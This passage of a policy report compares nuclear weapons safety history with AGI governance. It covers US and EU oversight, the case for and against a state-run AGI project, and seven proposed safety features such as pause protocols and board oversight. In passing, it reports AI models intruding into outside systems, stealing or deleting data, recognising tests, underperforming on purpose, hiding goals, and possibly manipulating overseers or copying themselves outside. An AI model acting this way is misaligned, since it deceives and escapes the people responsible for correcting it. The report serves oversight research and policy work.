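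American federal oversight of these companies is still largely voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. After Meta's incident, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. She asked Meta when it had detected the intrusion and whether it had told any federal agency.

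In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. The audits' value will depend on what those standards require and whether anyone publishes the results.

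The European Commission has stronger powers over AI companies than the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has ever had over weapons plants. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Those investigations may test whether the law covers such incidents, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes them.

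Some American states have passed laws requiring AI companies to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but takes effect only in January 2027. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a company might not have to report a test in which its model only stole or deleted a stranger's data.

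## What the nuclear record implies for a government-run AGI project

Arguments about a government-run AGI project are mostly about power, espionage and competition. Safety comes up in nearly all of them, but few people on either side reason from particular nuclear accidents. The accident record is only indirect evidence about such a project, and the inference is sound only if the project would share the conditions that caused the accidents.

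### The case for government control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project in 2024. In "The Project," part of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running AGI development by 2027 or 2028, probably through a joint venture with the leading companies. He compared letting a startup develop superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to building atomic bombs "by letting Uber just improvise."

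His main safety argument was that if alignment tests gave worrying results, a single national project could give up part of its lead to be cautious, whereas a company that paused for three months might lose to one that didn't. He also thought that only a government could keep foreign spies out, and that no chief executive should command what would amount to a weapon. But he admitted he was not confident that a government project would handle the safety decisions competently. In 2026 the White House asked the companies for voluntary commitments instead of merging them.

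Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives an economic reason to expect companies to take more risk. Unlike a national project, he argues, a company doesn't have to count the harm it may do to everyone else. Suppose a disaster would do damage *D*, a precaution would cut its probability by *r*, and the developer would bear a share *b* of the damage. A developer that considers only its own losses will pay for the precaution if the cost *c* is low enough that

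*c* < *b* × *r* × *D*.

If a $10 billion precaution makes a $10 trillion disaster one percentage point less likely, it is worth $100 billion to the world. The owners of a $500 billion company can lose at most the company's value, which is 5 percent of the damage, so they would value the precaution at $5 billion and refuse it. A government whose own country would suffer a quarter of the damage would value it at $25 billion and pay for it.

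TEPCO's decision not to raise the defenses at Fukushima fits this argument. State nuclear programs fit it less well, because the officials who make the decisions rarely bear the state's losses. The managers who buried or dumped waste at American weapons plants never had to pay for the cleanup. The planners of Castle Bravo put much of the risk on Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen, who could not vote in U.S. elections.

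Belfield ranks a national project above a private one for safety and protection against theft, but below it on misuse and the danger of provoking other countries. He prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, because several governments would have to discuss the evidence before anyone took a large risk. He concedes this would be the hardest of the three to set up.

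In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should seize the AI companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and control over it a question of sovereignty. One of his complaints also supports Belfield's argument. He says Anthropic has backed a draft bill under which regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage.

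Another argument for government control, largely unrelated to accidents, concerns what would happen if the first AGI project became powerful enough to govern the world. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, argues that a group of democratic governments would be preferable to a company in that case, because companies have no experience of governing and answer to shareholders. It presents this as one consideration among many.

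### The case against

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson are more doubtful about a single project for the United States and its allies. They say it is very unclear whether merging the existing projects would help, but their best guess is that it would do harm by concentrating power. A merger would remove rival companies, which have the expertise to find faults in one another's systems and a motive to publicize them. Hadshar and Davidson also think regulation could curb the worst effects of domestic competition.

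In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of losing control of AI as high whether a US national project or lightly regulated companies build it. They rate the national project better on misuse but worse on the risks of war and a lasting authoritarian regime. They concede that a government could stop one domestic project more easily than several, but they would rather see governments build the means to halt AI development everywhere.

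Adam Thierer objects to government ownership on principle in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The proposals he opposes include Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. He argues that officials would choose which technical approaches to develop, which would harm competition and innovation, and he prefers general taxes and regulations. His argument could also apply to safety, since a monopoly that backed the wrong approach to alignment would have no competitor to show that another worked better.

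Gibbons criticizes the Manhattan Project analogy more than government action itself. Much of the harm she fears would come from people misusing a model after a company releases it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. She wants to give the US government time to deal with these threats.

A few writers draw on the nuclear safety record. An opinion piece in Common Dreams opposes a second Manhattan Project partly because wartime secrecy suppressed scientists' dissent in the first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) mentions the risk of igniting the atmosphere and borrows from the design of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Both focus on how officials made decisions. Examining each cause of the accidents in the plants, waste tanks and bombers can test these arguments further.

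### Haste

Haste contributed to accidents both at state-run Mayak and at the private plants in Wood River and Tokaimura. State ownership made deadlines harder to resist in one respect, because the government that set them also controlled the people who might have objected.

A government AGI project would remove some of this pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could set one threshold for pausing without losing ground to a less careful American competitor. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer got ahead.

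Forethought thinks that pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead over China and so leave time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had justified its project as a race would find it politically harder to stop. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

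A government can also rush because it has misjudged its rival. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb, but work continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the Trinity test. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She thinks Western observers have overestimated China's progress in AI too, citing the alarm over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025.

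The best evidence that a state can put safety ahead of speed is the 2013 shutdown at Los Alamos, where parts of the plutonium building stayed closed for nearly four years. Few companies could survive such a long closure. But the government gave up little by waiting, because no rival was about to overtake the United States in making plutonium cores. An AGI project founded to beat China could fall behind if it paused, so the decision to shut down would be much harder.

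### Secrecy

Secrecy hurt the public at Mayak and Hanford, and it also led to poor decisions inside the American program. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a wartime dispute over how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Groves thought it would take a long time, while Vannevar Bush, James Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard believed the Soviets could get high-grade uranium ore and build one fairly quickly. Groves's rules kept people in each part of the project from knowing much about the other parts, and they stifled the three men's objections. After the war, the public trusted Groves more than his critics because people assumed he knew the most secrets. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the critics' warnings proved more accurate than his predictions.

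The military officers who planned for nuclear war were also poorly informed. A January 1946 plan called for 98 atomic bombs and another 98 in reserve, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally complained that Groves was withholding intelligence from them.

Companies have a milder form of the same problem. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' message board weeks before the company's leaders understood what it meant. But a state can classify an accident, whereas a company can't prosecute an outsider, such as Hugging Face, for describing one. A state can also hide a project's budget. Belfield notes that the Manhattan Project's managers kept part of its funding secret from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress.

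A state AGI project would therefore probably be more secretive than AI companies are now. Situational Awareness describes researchers working in a secure facility under constant monitoring. But Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat all of the wartime secrecy, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

The main justification for secrecy is that a rival could steal a finished model by copying a file. Forethought expects a single project to be better protected than several companies but also a more tempting target. The nuclear precedent is discouraging because Soviet spies got inside Los Alamos despite its security. According to Hatz's summary, Ord concluded from this that AI developers should not put off safety research until the last moment and rely on secrecy to give them time. A project would have good reason to secure its models, but it would repeat Groves's mistake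 if it also kept its own experts from comparing what they knew.

### Self-regulation and the Energy Department's AI program

State ownership contributed more to self-regulation in the nuclear weapons programs than to haste or secrecy. American weapons plants did not need outside licenses because the government owned them. AI companies in the United States also largely regulate themselves, but Congress could change that by law, and the European Commission can already fine them. The Commission would have much less power over an American government laboratory.

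*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that national security agencies are heading for a race to the bottom in the risks they accept from foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most current AI. It says American nuclear researchers devised the first frameworks for analyzing such risks during the Cold War, and argues that military AI should also have to meet established limits on risk. Limits alone would not be enough, since the Air Force bypassed a main safeguard on its F-4 fighters despite the Pentagon's 1968 limits.

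Rickover's naval reactor program shows that a state program can regulate itself, even when it is secret and under time pressure, if one office has the power to refuse. The outcome of a government-run AGI project would depend heavily on which agency ran it and who inside it had that power.

The most obvious candidate to run a government AGI project is the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories and now leads the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI to speed up research. President Trump created the program by executive order on November 24, 2025. It involves the NNSA and all 17 of the department's national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, heads the program, the National Energy Technology Laboratory reports.

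The program developed quickly in 2026. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE launches Genesis consortium* (2026) reports that the department started a partnership with companies and universities on February 9. That week it published a list of 26 research challenges. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Myshatyn's *Genesis Mission* (2026) describes how, by May, the plans included a shared platform for the department's and the NNSA's scientific data.

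The Genesis Mission's stated purpose is to apply AI to science and engineering, so it is not an AGI project. But it includes weapons work, as Scientific American reports in *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a network of watchdog groups, warns in *Project Genesis at LLNL* of an oversight gap at the Livermore weapons laboratory.

If the government decided to build AGI, the Department of Energy could offer supercomputers, secure sites and long experience of classified research. But Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the department's nuclear facilities, not AI models, and the department has been restricting the board's access even to those facilities. It is reasonable to worry that it might also resist outside inspection of an AGI project, unless Congress gave the job of regulating the project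 to somebody else.

### Failed predictions and slow repairs

Ownership had little to do with the failed predictions. Castle Bravo's designers, who worked for a state, and Anthropic, a private company, both misjudged what they had built. A state AGI project would hire many of the same researchers as private companies, so it would start with the same gaps in knowledge.

A government could fund a second team, give it full access to the project, and tell it to look for reasons to stop, as Ord suggests the Manhattan Project should have done. Companies can invite outside reviewers, but OpenAI chose what its reviewers could examine. A government might limit its reviewers too.

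Slow repair is a failing more particular to governments. NORAD changed its procedures within months of its false alarms, but the government took about ten years to begin modifying its older bombs. Public bodies often have to ask politicians for money before they can fix a problem. AI companies have been faster, though OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 held for only days.

A state AGI project could avoid some of the delay, because engineers can replace software faster than they can refit thousands of bombs. A flaw would be harder to fix if it required new chips, a new building or a new training run costing billions. Pride could also delay fixes, as it did at Sandia, because officials who had assured Congress that a model was safe would be reluctant to reopen the question.

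### How an AGI failure would differ from a nuclear accident

Criticality accidents were unusually easy to learn from. The physics was already understood, the people hurt were mostly in the same room, and the plant was left standing, so engineers could investigate what had happened.

A misaligned AGI might fail in a way nobody had foreseen. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough model could manipulate its overseers or copy itself to outside computers before its training was complete. If people then lost control of it, they might never get another chance. Suppose a project builds ten systems in turn, each with a 3 percent chance of a failure that nobody can undo. Its chance of getting through all ten is

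0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74 percent.

The nuclear plants could lower their accident rate because the survivors learned from each accident. The AGI project in this example would have to reduce its 3 percent risk without first observing the failure it was trying to prevent.

Testing AI models is also less reliable than measuring critical mass was. A plutonium solution behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that AI models can sometimes recognize a test, and that some deliberately underperform on tests or conceal their goals.

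AI developers have some advantages over the plutonium plants. The investigators at Mayak never learned who had moved five liters of solution in 1953, whereas Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts and rerun an incident from different points. A project can also learn from the break-ins of 2026, which were real failures that did little damage. Nobody knows whether lessons from these models will still apply to much more capable ones.

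Nuclear history can still be useful despite these differences. The works in Hatz's review use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence and to make ambitious proposals thinkable. The differences can also be instructive. For example, nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but AI software is much harder to monitor, which led several researchers to propose controlling the chips instead.

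The same reasoning applies to accidents. AI developers have no equivalent of the vessel shapes that nuclear engineers knew to be safe, so they need protections that work without such knowledge and a willingness to stop. Hatz also reports that any such lesson is limited because there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with a different owner or a slower schedule.

Most of these differences make AGI more dangerous for every developer, so they do not favor companies over governments. But they make learning after an accident less important, and prediction, internal dissent and the ability to pause more important. The state nuclear programs had a mixed record on prediction and a poor one on dissent, and they became willing to stop work only after decades of accidents.

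### Seven safety features and the nuclear failures they address

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She proposes seven features, informed by interviews with experts, that would make such a project safer if it happened. Each has a rough counterpart in the nuclear record, though most of the pairings below are not hers:

| Safety feature | Main requirement | Related nuclear failure |
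|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular risk reports, emergency messages and a protected way to dissent | Mayak's operators told nobody about a chain reaction in 1953 |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt training, and restarting requires a safety case | Mayak and Y-12 restarted within days of serious accidents |
| Board oversight | Independent experts can forbid the training or use of a model | The energy secretary can reject the Safety Board's recommendations |
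| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices and another estimates the risk | The Army's risk figure for its Safeguard missiles missed a dangerous short circuit |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts who do not build AGI assess rivals' progress | Groves misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | The United States and the Soviet Union rushed production with no agreed limits |
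| Automated research plan | The project limits how far AI can speed up its own development | Around 1960, plants' output grew faster than their attention to criticality safety |

Under the pause rule, even a junior worker who suspected an imminent danger could stop a training run by telling one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, so that it could not talk them out of acting. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the rule, but thinks this requirement would limit the damage. False alarms would also be less dangerous than at NORAD, because the response would be to stop work rather than prepare bombers for takeoff.

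For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US government system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disagreements, she suggests following the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for dissenting staff, in which a three-person panel reviews the complaint. She wants dissenters to be able to send a representative in their place, since fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels. Channels like these might have helped Bush, Conant and Szilard.

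Her proposed board would be much stronger than the Safety Board. Congress would give it the power to block the project at several checkpoints, including before training, before the project used a model internally and before a model got access to new systems. A supermajority would have to vote to continue. The developers would first have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe.

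She would fill this board much as the government fills the Safety Board, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. That method has left four of the Safety Board's five seats empty. If an AGI board with that many vacancies could not approve anything, the project would halt. If the project could continue without a vote, a president could escape oversight by not nominating anyone. The law would have to specify which rule applied. Finding qualified members would also be hard, because AI researchers disagree about the danger and about who counts as an expert on it.

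The limit on automated research addresses a problem that the nuclear plants had in a milder form. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI systems made development thirty times faster, people might need at least thirty times as many hours to review the work. She wants a hard limit on the speed-up because no project could hire enough qualified reviewers quickly.

She acknowledges that a project following these rules would probably have to delay AGI, because nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model far more capable than today's. A government that had started the project to win a race would be strongly tempted to relax the rules. Forethought asks what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and none of the seven features is a complete answer.

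Several nuclear failures would remain possible even if the project adopted all seven features. Villagers on the Techa needed someone to tell them not to drink the water, but most of the proposed warnings go to the project's leaders, its auditors and the president. An inspector general would report to Congress only twice a year, and the public would then get the reports without the classified parts. The board could stop dangerous work, but it could not make Congress fund repairs, and getting that funding was part of the difficulty with the older bombs. The features also don't settle who would compensate people the project harmed. Some researchers in Hatz's review have looked to nuclear liability law for an answer, but in the American weapons program that law protected contractors even when they were grossly negligent.

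The features could also fail together. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that, with the board's approval, the risk-monitoring team might use the project's own AI models to forecast dangers. A misaligned model could then corrupt both the research and the estimate of the research's risks. To prevent this, the project would need people who could assess its risks without relying on those models.
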